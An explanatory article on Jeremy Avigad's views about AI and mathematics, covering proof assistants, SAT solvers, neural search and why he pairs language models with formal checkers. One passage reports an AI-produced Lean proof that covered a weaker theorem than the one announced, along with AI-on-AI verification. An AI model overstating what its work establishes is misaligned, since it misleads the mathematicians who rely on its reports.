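# Jeremy Avigad on AI and Large Language Models in Mathematics

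## Who is Jeremy Avigad, and what does he mean by "AI for mathematics"?

Jeremy Avigad is a logician at Carnegie Mellon University, where he is a professor in the philosophy and mathematical sciences departments. He studies formal proof, which is mathematics written in a language so exact that a computer can check each step. Since 2023 he has also written and lectured about artificial intelligence for a general audience of mathematicians. He uses the term more broadly than most people now do. His "AI for mathematics" includes programs that check proofs and programs that search by exact logical rules, as well as the large language models (systems such as ChatGPT, which generate text from patterns learned in data) that get most of the attention.

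He began working on these subjects long before the present excitement. According to Carnegie Mellon University's *Faculty Spotlight*, he trained as a mathematician and never expected to end up in a philosophy department. His publications listed in Academic Influence's *Jeremy Avigad* include a computer-checked proof of the prime number theorem, which describes how primes become rarer among larger numbers (2005); a computer-checked proof of the odd order theorem, a deep result about finite groups (2013); and a paper introducing the Lean proof assistant (2015). In 2021 he became director of Carnegie Mellon's new center for formal mathematics, which the entrepreneur Charles Hoskinson endowed with $20 million.

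Avigad's most public post is director of the Institute for Computer-Aided Reasoning in Mathematics (ICARM), which opened at Carnegie Mellon on September 1, 2025, as a three-year pilot. The idea for the institute dates from 2023 and responds to a US National Academies workshop, whose proceedings appeared as *Artificial Intelligence to Assist Mathematical Reasoning* (2023). The National Science Foundation (NSF) is funding the institute with $6.6 million, according to its award record, *Institute for Computer-Aided Reasoning in Mathematics*. The Simons Foundation provides additional support, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *New NSF Institute at CMU Will Help Mathematicians Harness AI*. ICARM's *Mission* states that the institute aims to help mathematicians take advantage of new reasoning technologies while keeping mathematics central, to bring mathematicians together with computer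 scientists and students, and to make both the mathematics and the technology accessible to everyone.

The unusual part of the plan is a staff of "innovation engineers." In his slides for a November 2025 talk, *Mathematics in the Age of AI*, Avigad explained that he wanted them because existing tools and their documentation are not written with mathematicians in mind, mathematicians have little time to learn the tools, and some of the necessary work is tedious and earns no academic credit. The engineers teach, answer technical questions, maintain software and connect mathematicians with computer science and industry. The pilot has room for three, and the first, David Renshaw, had joined by early November 2025 (Avigad 2025, *innovation engineer at ICARM*). The inaugural workshop, held in October 2025 with an older institute in Berkeley, gives some idea of the intended effect. According to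 Roberts (2026), in *The NSF Mathematics Institutes*, it brought together specialists in partial differential equations and people who knew Lean. Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist in the Lean group, remarked that he would not normally work with such specialists.

Avigad therefore has a stake in the adoption of the technology he writes about, and he acknowledges it. In his March 2026 essay *Mathematicians in the Age of AI*, he wrote that as director of an institute meant to support the new tools, he "may be complicit in the disruption" they cause, but added that all mathematicians who fail to respond will be complicit.

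He also has an older stake in how broad the label is. Avigad (2025), in *Is Mathematics Obsolete?*, recalled that the rise of neural networks had felt like an existential threat to researchers who had devoted their lives to logic. Once people began to use "AI for mathematics" for logical methods as well, he and his colleagues could "ride the AI wave." The broad definition puts his own field in a category that attracts money and students. That does not make it a bad definition, but when he later complained that language models crowd out other methods, his own field was among them.

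### Proof assistants and their libraries

In his surveys, Avigad divides the field into three families. The first is proof assistants and the libraries that people build with them. In a proof assistant, a user writes definitions and proofs in a formal language, and the software checks every step. Formalization means rewriting ordinary mathematics in such a language. Logicians showed early in the twentieth century that most mathematics could be formalized in principle, and the first proof assistants, around 1970, made it possible in practice.

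Lean is a widely used, open-source proof assistant, and Mathlib is its shared library of checked mathematics, which volunteers around the world write and maintain. The library matters as much as the software because a proof at the research frontier rests on definitions and theorems from fields such as algebra and analysis, and somebody has to formalize those first. This is why Avigad (2023), in *Mathematics and the Formal Turn*, considered libraries a better measure of progress than famous theorems.

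Proof assistants catch errors, but Avigad prefers to compare them to word processors, whose main benefit is that they make revision easy. Once a proof is in digital form, a mathematician can drop a hypothesis and see which steps fail, or change a definition and repair whatever breaks. In his 2023 essay, Avigad cites an observation by Riccardo Brasca, a Lean user, that when someone adds a more general version of a theorem to the library, an automatic check can flag every later theorem that still carries the old, unnecessary assumption. When mathematics is on paper, nobody can track down and revise all the articles that relied on a fifty-year-old result.

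Avigad was still using the comparison in 2026, when he talked to Johndrow for *From Proof to Program*. It makes formalization sound easier than it is, since people learn to use a word processor in an afternoon. Avigad concedes in the 2023 essay that formalization "can be a pain in the neck" and that most cutting-edge mathematics was then out of reach. Far more of it is now within reach. The history page on Lean's website lists, under September 2026, Anthropic's announcement of a Lean formalization of Fermat's Last Theorem. AI systems now do much of the labor automatically, which is called autoformalization.

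### Symbolic AI

Symbolic AI works with explicit logical expressions and exact rules of inference. Neural AI learns statistical patterns from data and stores them as adjustable strengths of the connections between simple units in a neural network. Avigad illustrates each approach with a champion chess program. His symbolic example is IBM's Deep Blue, which beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, and his neural example is AlphaZero, which learned by playing against itself.

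A proof assistant is also symbolic by this division, and Avigad classed it that way in 2023. His second family is automated reasoning, in which the software searches for the argument, whereas a person using a proof assistant has to supply it.

The main tool here is the SAT solver, a program that decides whether a formula of propositional logic can be made true. For example, the formula "if P or Q, then Q and R" is true when P and Q are both false, because the "if" part is then false. With three variables, you can check all eight cases by hand. Industrial formulas have tens of millions of variables, and according to Avigad's slides, modern solvers often settle them in minutes. To use a solver in mathematics, a researcher translates a question into a formula, for instance one that can be made true only if a counterexample exists, and runs the solver on it.

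Avigad's standard example is Keller's conjecture. In 1930 Ott-Heinrich Keller conjectured that whenever equal cubes fill a space of any number of dimensions, at least two of them share a complete face. This is easy to believe for square tiles on a floor, where some two tiles share a full edge however the rows are shifted. Perron proved the conjecture up to dimension 6 in 1940. Lagarias and Shor refuted it in dimensions 10 and up in 1992, and Mackey did the same for 8 and 9 in 2002, which left dimension 7. Corrádi and Szabó had meanwhile converted the question about infinite space into one about whether certain finite networks contain a large enough group of points that are all linked to one another. In 2020 Brakensiek, Heule, Mackey and Narváez encoded the remaining case as a formula, cut down an enormous search using symmetry, and used a SAT solver to show that no counterexample exists.

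Results of this kind can be wrong because solvers have bugs and people make mistakes when translating a problem into a formula. Avigad wrote in 2023 that a complete verification seemed "within reach." By November 2025 he could report that Joshua Clune and James Gallicchio had used the proof assistant Lean to verify the reduction to a finite problem, that Gallicchio had verified the encoding, and that an independent program had checked the solver's output. Cayden Codel had also verified the checking program.

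### Machine learning without a language model

Machine learning, the third family, covers systems that learn a rule or strategy from data or from trial and error. It includes language models as well as much smaller systems. Mathematicians have used neural networks, for example, to spot an unsuspected relation between properties of knots and to find approximate solutions to differential equations. In his slides, Avigad works through an example that involves no language, from *Constructions in combinatorics via neural networks* (Wagner, 2021).

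The subject is graphs, meaning points (vertices) with lines (edges) between some of them. A graph is connected if one can get from any vertex to any other along the edges. Two numbers matter. The largest eigenvalue, λ₁, comes from the table that records which vertices are neighbors, and it tends to be larger in graphs with more connections. The matching number, μ, is the greatest number of edges one can choose so that no two of them meet at a vertex. The conjecture, which itself came from a computer program called AutoGraphiX, was that every connected graph with n ≥ 3 vertices satisfies

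λ₁ + μ ≥ √(n−1) + 1.

A star, with one hub and an edge from the hub to every other vertex, meets this bound exactly. Its largest eigenvalue is √(n−1), and its matching number is 1 because every edge uses the hub. So the conjecture is that no connected graph on n vertices has a smaller sum than the star, and one counterexample would refute it.

Wagner used reinforcement learning, in which a system acts, receives a score (the reward) and adjusts itself to score better. The score here is λ₁ + μ, and lower is better. A graph with 19 vertices has 171 possible edges, so building one takes 171 yes-or-no decisions. The program takes the possible edges one at a time. For each edge, it feeds the decisions so far into a small neural network, which returns a probability, and the program then randomly includes or omits the edge according to that probability. It computes the score only when the graph is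 finished. After building a large batch of graphs, the program ranks them, keeps the best few percent, and adjusts the network to make the choices that produced those graphs slightly more likely. Then it builds another batch. The network has no information about graph theory or about how the program calculates the score.

It typically took a few hours on an ordinary PC. The network first settled on graphs without closed loops, then on graphs with two hubs, and after about 5,000 rounds the score dropped below the conjectured minimum. The winning graph has two hubs with eight leaves each, plus one vertex in the middle connected to both hubs.

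One can check this by hand by writing 1 on each leaf, 2 on the middle vertex and √10 on each hub. At every vertex, the numbers on its neighbors then add up to √10 times its own number, so √10 is an eigenvalue, and it is the largest one because all the numbers are positive. Every edge touches one of the two hubs, so the matching number is 2. The sum is √10 + 2 ≈ 5.16, below the conjectured minimum of √18 + 1 ≈ 5.24. Splitting the star's hub in two adds 1 to the matching number but lowers the largest eigenvalue by about 1.08. On 17 vertices the same design only ties with the star, at exactly 5, and Wagner found no counterexample with 18 vertices or fewer.

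This was a modest discovery, because Wagner learned afterwards that Stevanović had already refuted the conjecture with a graph of 600 vertices. The program's contribution was a far smaller example. Another case in the same paper is better evidence that the method is useful. Wagner tried the network on a conjecture of Aouchiche and Hansen about distances in graphs, and after a few days its best graph on 30 vertices was still not a counterexample. But he could see what shape it was tending toward, and by enlarging that shape himself he found a counterexample with 203 vertices. In 2023 Avigad described the method as one where the mathematician designs a game and lets the computer learn to play it. *A Systematization of the Wagner Framework* (2024) sets out four such games for building graphs. Some of the successors that Avigad lists, such as Google DeepMind's FunSearch and AlphaEvolve, do use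 language models, so the two kinds of work are no longer clearly separate.

### Where the families meet

A neural theorem prover is a neural system, usually built on a language model, that writes proofs in either ordinary or formal language. When it writes in Lean, the proof assistant accepts the attempt or reports where it fails, and the system can try again. Such a system is neurosymbolic, meaning that it combines a neural network with symbolic tools such as a proof checker. Not every neural prover is neurosymbolic. After the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, four groups claimed gold-medal performance, Harmonic and ByteDance with formal proofs and OpenAI and Google DeepMind with proofs in ordinary language. Avigad noted in March 2026 that many systems now move back and forth between formal and ordinary language.

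The division of labor is easier to see in LeanHammer, a more modest tool that Avigad helped develop (*Premise Selection for a Lean Hammer*, 2025). It fills in steps that look obvious to a mathematician but depend on finding the right facts in the library. A neural network selects theorems that are likely to be relevant, an automated reasoner searches for a proof that uses them, and Lean checks the result. If the network selects badly, the user gets no proof, but Lean will not accept an incorrect one.

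Avigad uses "AI for mathematics" broadly. In his August 2026 essay, *What is mathematics now, and what should it be?*, he includes curated libraries and even "new means of interaction and collaboration," though few computer scientists would call a curated library AI. A phrase on ICARM's *Resources* page, "computational technologies that can assist mathematical reasoning," better describes what he means.

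### Talks and essays, 2023 to 2026

- April 2023: "Is Mathematics Obsolete?", a talk at the Santa Fe Institute in which he first took up the question.
- June 2023: a talk at the National Academies workshop on AI and mathematical reasoning.
- November 2023: *Mathematics and the Formal Turn*, an essay on what proof assistants can do for mathematicians.
- February 2025: *Is Mathematics Obsolete?*, the essay that grew out of the Santa Fe talk.
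- November 2025: *Mathematics in the Age of AI*, slides that survey the three families.
- Undated, but later than the 2025 Olympiad: *AI for Mathematics Research and Education*, slides that extend the survey to teaching.
- March 2026: *Mathematicians in the Age of AI*, an essay on what AI will do to the profession.
- August 2026: *What is mathematics now, and what should it be?*, an essay on what mathematicians should want from AI.

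## Why does he want language models paired with formal proof checkers?

A language model can suggest a proof but cannot guarantee that it is correct, so Avigad argues for pairing it with a proof checker, which can guarantee correctness but does not suggest proofs. He was already making this argument in June 2023, at the National Academies workshop that ICARM grew out of.

According to the National Academies' *Current Challenges and Barriers* (2023), he argued that mathematicians need both neural methods, which can reveal patterns and connections, and symbolic methods, which can help produce precise answers. He drew a parallel with empirical and mathematical knowledge. Empirical knowledge is imprecise, but mathematics offers a precise way to reason about it. A model fitted to data may be only approximate, but one can still work out exactly what follows from it.

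In the discussion afterwards, Avigad remarked that machine learning generally relies on benchmarks, the fixed sets of problems researchers use to score AI systems, whereas in mathematics the question may not be clear at the outset and new questions keep arising. He had nevertheless helped build a benchmark, ProofNet, which tests automatic theorem provers on problems from undergraduate textbooks. The usual benchmark at the time, miniF2F, consisted of 488 problems, mainly from competitions. On a later panel, Avigad worried about making room for young researchers in the field. The National Academies account of his session records no prediction that AI would displace mathematicians.

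### A clear signal

Avigad gave the fuller argument in his November 2023 essay *Mathematics and the Formal Turn*. One can ask a language model for a proof in ordinary mathematical prose, or ask it to outline a formal proof and have an automated tool fill in the details. Avigad expected the formal approach to be better for discovering proofs, because a checker "provides a clear signal as to whether the result is successful."

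With this signal, a system searching for a proof can make thousands of attempts and keep the one that passes. A system in training can also learn from its own successes without a human grader, much as Wagner's graph-building program learned from a score a computer could calculate. With informal text, somebody has to read the result. Sean Welleck, a computer scientist who spoke at the same workshop, described asking experts to judge each step of a model's proofs for correctness and usefulness. Avigad thought that a checker's feedback might be key both to autoformalization and to systems that explore mathematics on their own.

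Long proofs make the problem worse. Alex Kontorovich, a number theorist at Rutgers University, calculates that if a model gets each step right 99% of the time, the chance that a 1,000-step proof is entirely right is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.004% (Kontorovich 2025, *The Shape of Math To Come*). This assumes that errors are independent and that the model never goes back to correct one, so it underestimates the chance of success for a system that revises its work. If a checker tests each step as the model writes it, the model can retry a bad step instead of losing the whole proof. At the same 99%, it needs on average about 1,010 attempts to complete all 1,000 steps.

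Avigad also called combining machine learning with symbolic AI arguably the most important challenge in AI. He wrote in 2023 that machine learning can process vast amounts of data but is poor at justifying results and getting details right, while symbolic AI handles the details but lacks intuition. Mathematicians start from a hunch and then subject it to exact rules, so he considered mathematics an ideal place to work on combining the two. He quoted Alan Turing, who suggested in 1950 that researchers should try both abstract activities such as chess and teaching a machine to understand English.

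### Draft, Sketch, and Prove

At the workshop, Avigad's example of a combined system was Draft, Sketch, and Prove, a method that Welleck and others had published in 2022. It works as follows:

1. A person or a language model drafts a proof in ordinary language.
2. A language model turns the draft into a formal sketch, which states the main intermediate claims but leaves out their justifications.
3. An automated prover tries to fill each gap by searching for a derivation from known facts.
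4. The proof assistant checks the completed proof.

The method needed little data. The team added informal versions to the 488 miniF2F problems and wrote 20 examples of turning an informal proof into a sketch. In the National Academies discussion, Kavitha Srinivas of IBM attributed the success with so little data partly to the symbolic tools. The model only had to learn to break a problem into pieces the prover could handle, not to write complete formal proofs.

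A false claim shows how the method catches mistakes. Suppose the draft relies on the claim that n² + n + 41 is prime for every n = 0, 1, 2 and so on. The formula gives 41, 43, 47, 53 and 61 for the first five values, and it continues to give primes up to n = 39, where the value is 1,601. At n = 40 it fails, because

40² + 40 + 41 = 40 × 41 + 41 = 41².

A human reader who tried thirty cases of the false claim would find nothing wrong. In Draft, Sketch, and Prove, the claim becomes a gap in the sketch. A false claim has no valid proof, so the prover cannot fill the gap and the whole proof never passes.

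A failed attempt, unlike a successful one, doesn't usually settle whether a claim is true, because provers also get stuck on true claims that are too hard or that depend on facts missing from the library. Sometimes a system can show that a claim is false by proving its negation, which is easy here because 1,681 = 41 × 41.

### Keller's conjecture as a chain of trust

Some work without language models divides searching from checking in the same way. In the proof of Keller's conjecture in dimension 7, a SAT solver did the searching. In his November 2025 slides, Avigad asked, "Should we trust the result?" He answered that Clune, Gallicchio and Codel had helped to verify the argument step by step, partly in Lean.

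The reduction turns a question about infinite space into a finite one. The finite question is about a seven-dimensional box with sides of length 2, whose opposite sides are joined so that a cube sticking out on one side comes back in on the other. Filling the box takes 2⁷ = 128 unit cubes. Two cubes do not overlap if their positions differ by exactly 1 in some direction, and they do not share a complete face if their positions also differ in another direction. If only finitely many positions are allowed in each direction, each possible cube becomes a point in a network, with two points linked when both conditions hold. A counterexample is a set of 128 points that are all linked to one another. The hard part is proving that such boxes account for every infinite arrangement.

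The encoding turns the network question into a logical formula that can be made true only if those 128 points exist. One constraint too many could make the formula impossible to satisfy even though a counterexample exists. The solver's result would then be correct for the formula but wrong for the network question.

**The solver's proof** supports its answer that no values make the formula true. A "yes" would be easy to check by substituting the values, but for a "no," modern solvers write out a proof. For example, suppose a formula requires "P or Q," "P or not Q" and "not P." The first two requirements together imply P, which contradicts the third, so no values satisfy all three. The real proof is a far longer series of simple steps, and an independent program checked it.

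**The checker** is itself software and could have bugs, so somebody had to verify it too.

Mathematicians then have to trust only Lean and the formal statement of the conjecture, not the solver, however complicated it is. Avigad wants the same arrangement for language models, whose unreliability is acceptable if something dependable checks their output.

### Have language models needed the checker?

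Avigad expected the formal route to be better at finding proofs, but the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad showed no advantage for it. Of the four groups that claimed gold-level performance, two worked formally and two in ordinary language. As Kontorovich acknowledged, a checker was therefore not necessary, at least for problems at that level.

Olympiad solutions, however, are short enough for people to grade. Kontorovich imagines an AI system that writes 100 research papers a day, 99 of them correct. He would have to read all 100 to find the bad one, and he might still miss it if the error were subtle. He would rather have ten papers a year with formal proofs. According to the National Academies' *Technical Advances Required to Expand Artificial Intelligence for Mathematical Reasoning* (2023), he had raised the same difficulty at the 2023 workshop, asking how anyone would certify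 the answers of a model trained only on ordinary language, even if it could solve professional problems.

Pairing language models with proof checkers has since resolved some open problems. Chaudhuri (2026), in *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search*, reported the first large-scale test. The best system, which paired language models with Lean, resolved 9 of 353 open problems posed by Paul Erdős, for a few hundred dollars each, and proved 44 of 492 conjectures from an online encyclopedia of number sequences. A basic version that alternated between writing a proof and checking it in Lean solved the same nine Erdős problems, although it cost more on the hardest ones.

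Much stronger results followed. On November 23, 2026, Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, a conjecture that Leslie Valiant made in 1979. It concerns two quantities calculated from a square table of numbers. For a table with rows (a, b) and (c, d), the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. The determinant is fairly quick to compute even for a large table, but Valiant conjectured that the number of additions and multiplications needed to compute the permanent grows faster than any power of the number of rows.

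According to *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (Aaronson, 2026), Anthropic's proof shows that the number of operations is at least about exp(c(log n)^(4/3)) for some positive constant c, and OpenAI's gives a similar bound with 5/4 in place of 4/3. Either bound rules out a polynomial number of operations, because any power nᵏ equals exp(k log n), and for large n both (log n)^(4/3) and (log n)^(5/4) outgrow every fixed multiple of log n.

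Anthropic's paper is 70 pages long, and its Lean version has roughly 73,000 lines in 324 files (Faisal 2026, *Claude Claims a Proof of VP ≠ VNP, Valiant's 47-Year-Old Conjecture*). OpenAI's paper also came with a formal proof (张 2026, *两大AI公司同日公布“VP≠VNP”问题证明*). According to the same report, Anthropic said its model found the proof, wrote the paper and translated the argument into Lean. Lean therefore certified the result, whether or not it also guided the search.

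Certification alone was valuable, because Lean had checked the proof before any mathematician had gone through all of it. Avigad had described a small precedent in his 2023 essay. Thomas Bloom solved a problem of Erdős and Ronald Graham, and within a few months, while the paper was still under review, he and Bhavik Mehta verified the solution in Lean. The mathematician Timothy Gowers thought this was the first serious contemporary result in mainstream mathematics that a referee did not have to check.

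The record only partly supports Avigad's claim that formal proof is the better way to discover mathematics, since informal systems have also done very well. The case for using formal proof to certify mathematics has grown stronger as models have improved, because they can now write proofs faster than people can read them.

By August 2026 Avigad was also arguing that language models are not the most efficient way to mechanize mathematical reasoning. He asked readers to imagine teaching one to multiply large numbers by talking through every digit it carries. A calculator does the multiplication faster and without mistakes. Avigad expects mathematicians to keep finding compact symbolic methods, as they always have. Unlike the argument from a clear signal, this one doesn't depend on language models making errors.

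### When the checked statement is the wrong one

A checker confirms that a proof establishes a formal statement, but not that the statement means what its author intended. In *A correspondence problem for mathematical proof*, DeDeo and Duede (2026) give an example that they trace to a 2019 talk by Avigad. Someone had set out to formalize quadratic reciprocity, a law about pairs of odd prime numbers, in the proof assistant Isabelle. Isabelle accepted the proof, but the definition of "prime" was faulty and no number satisfied it, so the theorem was true only because it applied to no numbers.

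Trying to prove that primes exist would have exposed the mistake immediately, since no proof was possible from that definition. Formalizers therefore test definitions on simple cases, for instance by confirming that 2 is prime and 4 is not. Sidharth Hariharan, who helped lead a project to formalize a theorem about sphere packing, told DeDeo and Duede that such testing is not foolproof but usually catches bugs. DeDeo and Duede conclude that confidence in a definition comes from accumulated evidence, even though the proof built on it is exact.

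Avigad raised this problem himself in 2023. He wrote that it is generally not a big concern for an elementary statement such as Bloom's, but that statements that build on complex machinery need a more careful audit. This is a reasonable but partial answer, because the audit is much smaller than the proof. A mathematician auditing the Lean version of VP ≠ VNP has to read the final statement and the definitions behind it, not all 73,000 lines.

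But somebody has to do it, and AI systems now write the statements as well as the proofs. In October 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic announced that their models had disproved the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture about how long a computer must take to solve the hardest problems of the kind SAT solvers handle. According to Novaknown's *Anthropic's AI-written ETH Proof Was Checked by Copies of the Same AI* (2026), OpenAI's Lean proof covers a weaker theorem than the one it announced. Anthropic disclosed in its paper that AI models, "not a mechanical check," had compared its Lean proof with the printed one. Lean gives no warning about such a mismatch because the printed theorem is not part of its input.

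Even when a formal statement faithfully expresses a theorem, a formal proof of it does not validate the argument on paper. DeDeo and Duede illustrate this with a flawed version of Euclid's proof that there is no largest prime. Its steps are to suppose that N is the largest prime, multiply all the whole numbers up to N, add 1 and conclude that the result is prime. For N = 5 the result is 121, which is 11 × 11. Lean can certify a sound proof of Euclid's theorem while the paper still contains this mistake.

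People who formalize by hand usually follow the original argument closely and leave many intermediate statements that a reader can compare with the paper. One proof by Gowers, Terence Tao and two colleagues has seventeen labeled results in about 13,000 words, and its Lean version has at least 910 declarations. An AI system doesn't have to follow the paper so closely. Avigad's proposed audit establishes the theorem, but anyone who wants to rely on the printed proof also has to compare it with the formal one.

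### Does a checked proof make anyone wiser?

The number theorist Michael Harris has a different objection. In a 2026 essay in Boston Review, he accepted that proof checkers reject a language model's fabrications, but wrote that "on their own" they "do not make us wiser." He took this standard from the mathematician Yuri Manin, who said that a good proof is one that makes us wiser. Harris thinks mathematicians want understanding, which they establish within a shared culture, and that translating an argument into another language and back is not enough. His example was Thomas Hales's project to formalize his own proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to pack equal spheres. Harris noted that when the project was complete, nobody claimed the process had made anyone wiser.

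Avigad's 2023 essay predates this criticism but offers material for an answer, including evidence about the same project. Avigad reported that methods from the Kepler formalization helped Hales prove other longstanding conjectures. He also described how the mathematician Peter Scholze, unsure about part of a difficult proof, challenged the Lean community to check it. During the work, Johan Commelin found an explicit object that could replace an abstract, indirect construction. Scholze said he had also learned "what actually makes the proof work," which is that it turns an awkward problem about real numbers into a better-behaved one about integers.

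These cases show that people can gain understanding from formalization by working through the details. Avigad conceded that spending enough time with any piece of mathematics might have the same effect. That benefit may disappear if an AI system does the formalizing. By March 2026 Avigad was close to Harris on this point. He called a formal proof "close to worthless" on its own when nobody had doubted the theorem, as with the sphere-packing result that an AI company had just finished formalizing. He said the value lay in revisiting the mathematics and building libraries for later work.

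Harris had written that many mathematicians imagine an AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about how primes are distributed, as a nightmare of a million lines. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge used Anthropic's models to prove a more general form of the hypothesis in 17.4 million lines of Lean code, according to *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (Aaronson, 2026). At fifty lines to a page, that is about 348,000 pages. The code settles whether the theorem is true, but no person could learn why by reading it from start to finish.

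How much this matters depends partly on what one wants from mathematics. Hales values its consistency and its "unparalleled reliability in support of science and civilization" (Hales 2026, *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*), and a checker serves that purpose directly. Harvard CMSA's *Report of Summit on Math Research in the Age of AI* (2026), from an October 2026 meeting of thirty-two mathematicians, recommends that formal proof supplement existing practice, with experts in each subject guiding the libraries.

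Avigad likewise wrote in 2023 that formalization should enhance mathematical exposition, not replace it. He described a prototype by Patrick Massot and Kyle Miller that turns a formal proof into formulaic but readable English. Readers can click on any step to see its justification. That would help someone stuck on a detail, but a reader facing 17.4 million lines would first need to know which steps contain the main ideas.

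## Does he think mathematics is still needed if AI can give the answers?

Avigad thinks people will need mathematics even if AI gives them correct answers, because they still have to work out what they want and decide what to do. He made this case in his February 2025 essay *Is Mathematics Obsolete?* and later gave an invited talk with the same title at ICML, a leading machine learning conference. The essay is mostly about practical decisions, such as whether a town should build a bridge, and contains little about proving theorems.

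### The case against mathematics

The essay opens with a contrast Avigad had drawn at the 2023 workshop between exact mathematical knowledge and approximate empirical knowledge. Philosophers have long disagreed about whether good concepts must come before experience or emerge from it. The second view seemed to gain support when neural networks, which learn from data, overtook symbolic methods in chess, language and image processing. Logic was prominent at Carnegie Mellon when Avigad arrived in 1996, but by 2025 he could not find the word "logic" on the university's web pages about AI.

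In the case against mathematics, as he states it, people have limited mental capacity, so they replace a complicated world with simplified objects they can reason about. Neural networks, the argument goes, can handle much more of the complexity directly, so mathematical representations are only "pale shadows" of it and people no longer need them.

Engineers, for example, have a standard formula for how far a beam sags when it rests on two supports and carries a fixed load at its middle. The sag is proportional to the cube of the span, so a beam twice as long sags eight times as much. The formula assumes a perfectly uniform beam, but real bridges have joints, rust and uneven wear. A neural network trained on sensor readings from thousands of bridges might predict the sag better without using the formula.

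Mathematicians might object that this confuses their subject with symbolic AI. They work by intuition and big ideas, which the rules of logic don't capture, and machine learning may suit that work just as well. Avigad accepts this, but replies that mathematics differs from other disciplines in how precisely mathematicians state and justify their claims. If people can make good decisions without that precision, the subject has lost much of its importance, however mathematicians get their ideas.

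### Why enjoyment is not enough

Avigad finds the beauty of mathematics an inadequate defense of it. Skuse, in *The Mathematician's Essay*, recalls that G. H. Hardy argued in 1940 for practicing mathematics as an art, for its own sake and not for its applications. Avigad objects that this defense gives people who don't enjoy mathematics no reason to support it and doesn't explain why children should have to spend so much time on it.

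He also doubts that the enjoyment would last on its own. He suggests that people may enjoy abstract thinking because it is so useful, and that they might feel differently if mathematics became a pastime like cricket or chess. This is speculation, and many people love chess although it has no practical use. In August 2026 Avigad offered some historical support, calling it "only a half-truth" that abstract questions are interesting in their own right. Abstract methods gained ground in the early twentieth century largely because they solved older problems in number theory, analysis and geometry. However, this made them useful to other mathematicians, which is not the kind of usefulness a town council would want.

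### The mayor's bridge

Avigad has two replies to the case against mathematics. The weaker one is that people need mathematics to tell an AI system what they want and to check what they get. He argues that we expect reasons from doctors, lawyers and contractors, and should expect them from AI too. But he thinks this reply "does not go far enough," because AI would still be at the center, supplying all the answers, and mathematics would only put them in terms people understand. His stronger reply is that people often don't know what they want, and mathematics helps them work it out.

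He illustrates both with the mayor of a growing town on a river. The mayor asks ChatGPT to design a bridge and receives instructions for the builders and attractive pictures for the council, and so far nobody has needed any mathematics.

Then the builders ask for blueprints with exact lengths, angles and tolerances. The mayor has to specify how much traffic the bridge must carry and how long it should last, and the council wants to know the cost. Since a collapse would be disastrous, engineers should also audit the calculations, by hand or with software they know. All of this supports the checking argument. Avigad had used a bridge to make only this point in June 2023, when, according to the National Academies, he remarked that it would be reassuring to have mathematical specifications and a proof of safety before anyone built a bridge to ChatGPT's design.

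The remaining questions support the deliberation argument. How will the bridge affect traffic over the coming decades? Should it have walkways, or is commercial traffic more urgent? Which residents will benefit, and which will suffer? How much should environmental damage count? ChatGPT cannot settle these questions by designing a better bridge, because the town has not yet decided what it wants from a bridge. Avigad writes that mathematics helps people come to terms with "measurements, costs, projections, causes and effects, likelihoods, and uncertainties."

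He gives no figures, but a small invented example shows how this could work. Suppose a bridge at the north site would save 9,000 people 4 minutes a day, and one at the south site would save 3,000 people 10 minutes a day. The totals are 36,000 and 30,000 minutes, so the north site looks better. Some council members want to give more weight to the southern residents, who have no other bridge nearby. If each of their minutes counts w times as much, the south site is better when

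30,000w > 36,000, that is, when w > 1.2.

The calculation shows exactly what the council members disagree about, which is whether a southern resident's minute should count at least 20% more than a northern resident's. It doesn't determine what w should be.

### Reliability and alignment

Avigad connects his argument to AI safety only briefly. He wants AI's answers to be reliable, aligned with the interests of the people who ask, and transparent, meaning that people can get the reasons as well as the answer. In his November 2025 slides, he listed reliability, explainability and alignment among his worries about AI in society and added, "Keeping mathematics in the loop is part of the solution." In March 2026, he said that people can use mathematics to ask precise questions and request justifications they can "check, query, and audit independently."

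The bridge example shows why "part of the solution" has to be a modest claim. Engineers can calculate whether a design will carry the load the mayor specified, but not whether that load was the right one to specify. A sound design is also no evidence that the AI system chose the site to benefit the town rather than a contractor.

### The two paths

Since Galileo, people have used mathematics in science, and also in practical fields such as economics and public policy. At the end of the essay, Avigad says they can either continue to do so, using AI to improve their mathematical models and understand them better, or bypass mathematics and accept AI's conclusions as if from an oracle. He thinks that people who choose the oracle turn their backs on science and give up part of what makes them human, "relinquishing agency over our practical decisions."

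In his slides on research and education, Avigad describes agency as the ability to make decisions by reasoning and deliberating, alone and with others. He says people lose it if they ask a question, get an answer and stop there. He suggests asking AI for its reasons, thinking them through and then asking more questions. In a September 2026 speech, the mathematician Ngô Bảo Châu similarly said that people can either surrender their intellect and wait for AI to feed them answers or ask it to help them understand more (Ngô (2026), in *Do Not Surrender the Quest to Understand*).

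Scientists already do something in between. Musser's *When AI Can Do It All, What Will Be Left* describes how physicists, cosmologists and economists train neural networks to imitate slow simulations and produce similar results much faster. Detectors at the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, discard 99.98% of their data, and AI helps physicists decide which data to discard. The physicists chose to delegate part of this judgment to a network, and they did so to test mathematical theories. This seems compatible with Avigad's first path, although the physicists accept many individual decisions without asking for reasons.

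People could also end up on the second path without choosing it. Maia Fraser, a mathematician at the University of Ottawa, warned at a 2025 meeting in Heidelberg that some changes may happen by default, before anyone has considered whether people want them (Harris (2025), in *Are we heading for a future of superintelligent AI mathematicians?*). For example, a town could hand its traffic forecasts to AI one year and its budget estimates the next, without ever voting on whether to stop deliberating.

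### "Priests to oracles"

Writing in *Mathematics*, Yang-Hui He (2025), a mathematical physicist at the London Institute for Mathematical Sciences, imagines a distant future in which AI settles every major conjecture and proposes new problems itself. He doesn't mind this prospect, and thinks mathematicians would still be of great value. They would "become priests to oracles" and interpret the results for everyone else, much as philosophers have spent centuries analyzing Plato.

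When an interviewer asked whether he was worried that AI might soon make a mathematical breakthrough, he replied, "Not at all" (Bischoff, in *Can AI make mathematics more human?*). He said he just wants to know the answers, and that Bach's music can move him even though he didn't compose it. He was less calm in Heidelberg, where he marveled that generative AI does mathematics so well without understanding it and asked, "Where is our place?" But he is still enthusiastic. Yang-Hui He (2026), in *Calabi-Yau at 50*, calls 2026 perhaps the most dramatic year in mathematics since Euclid.

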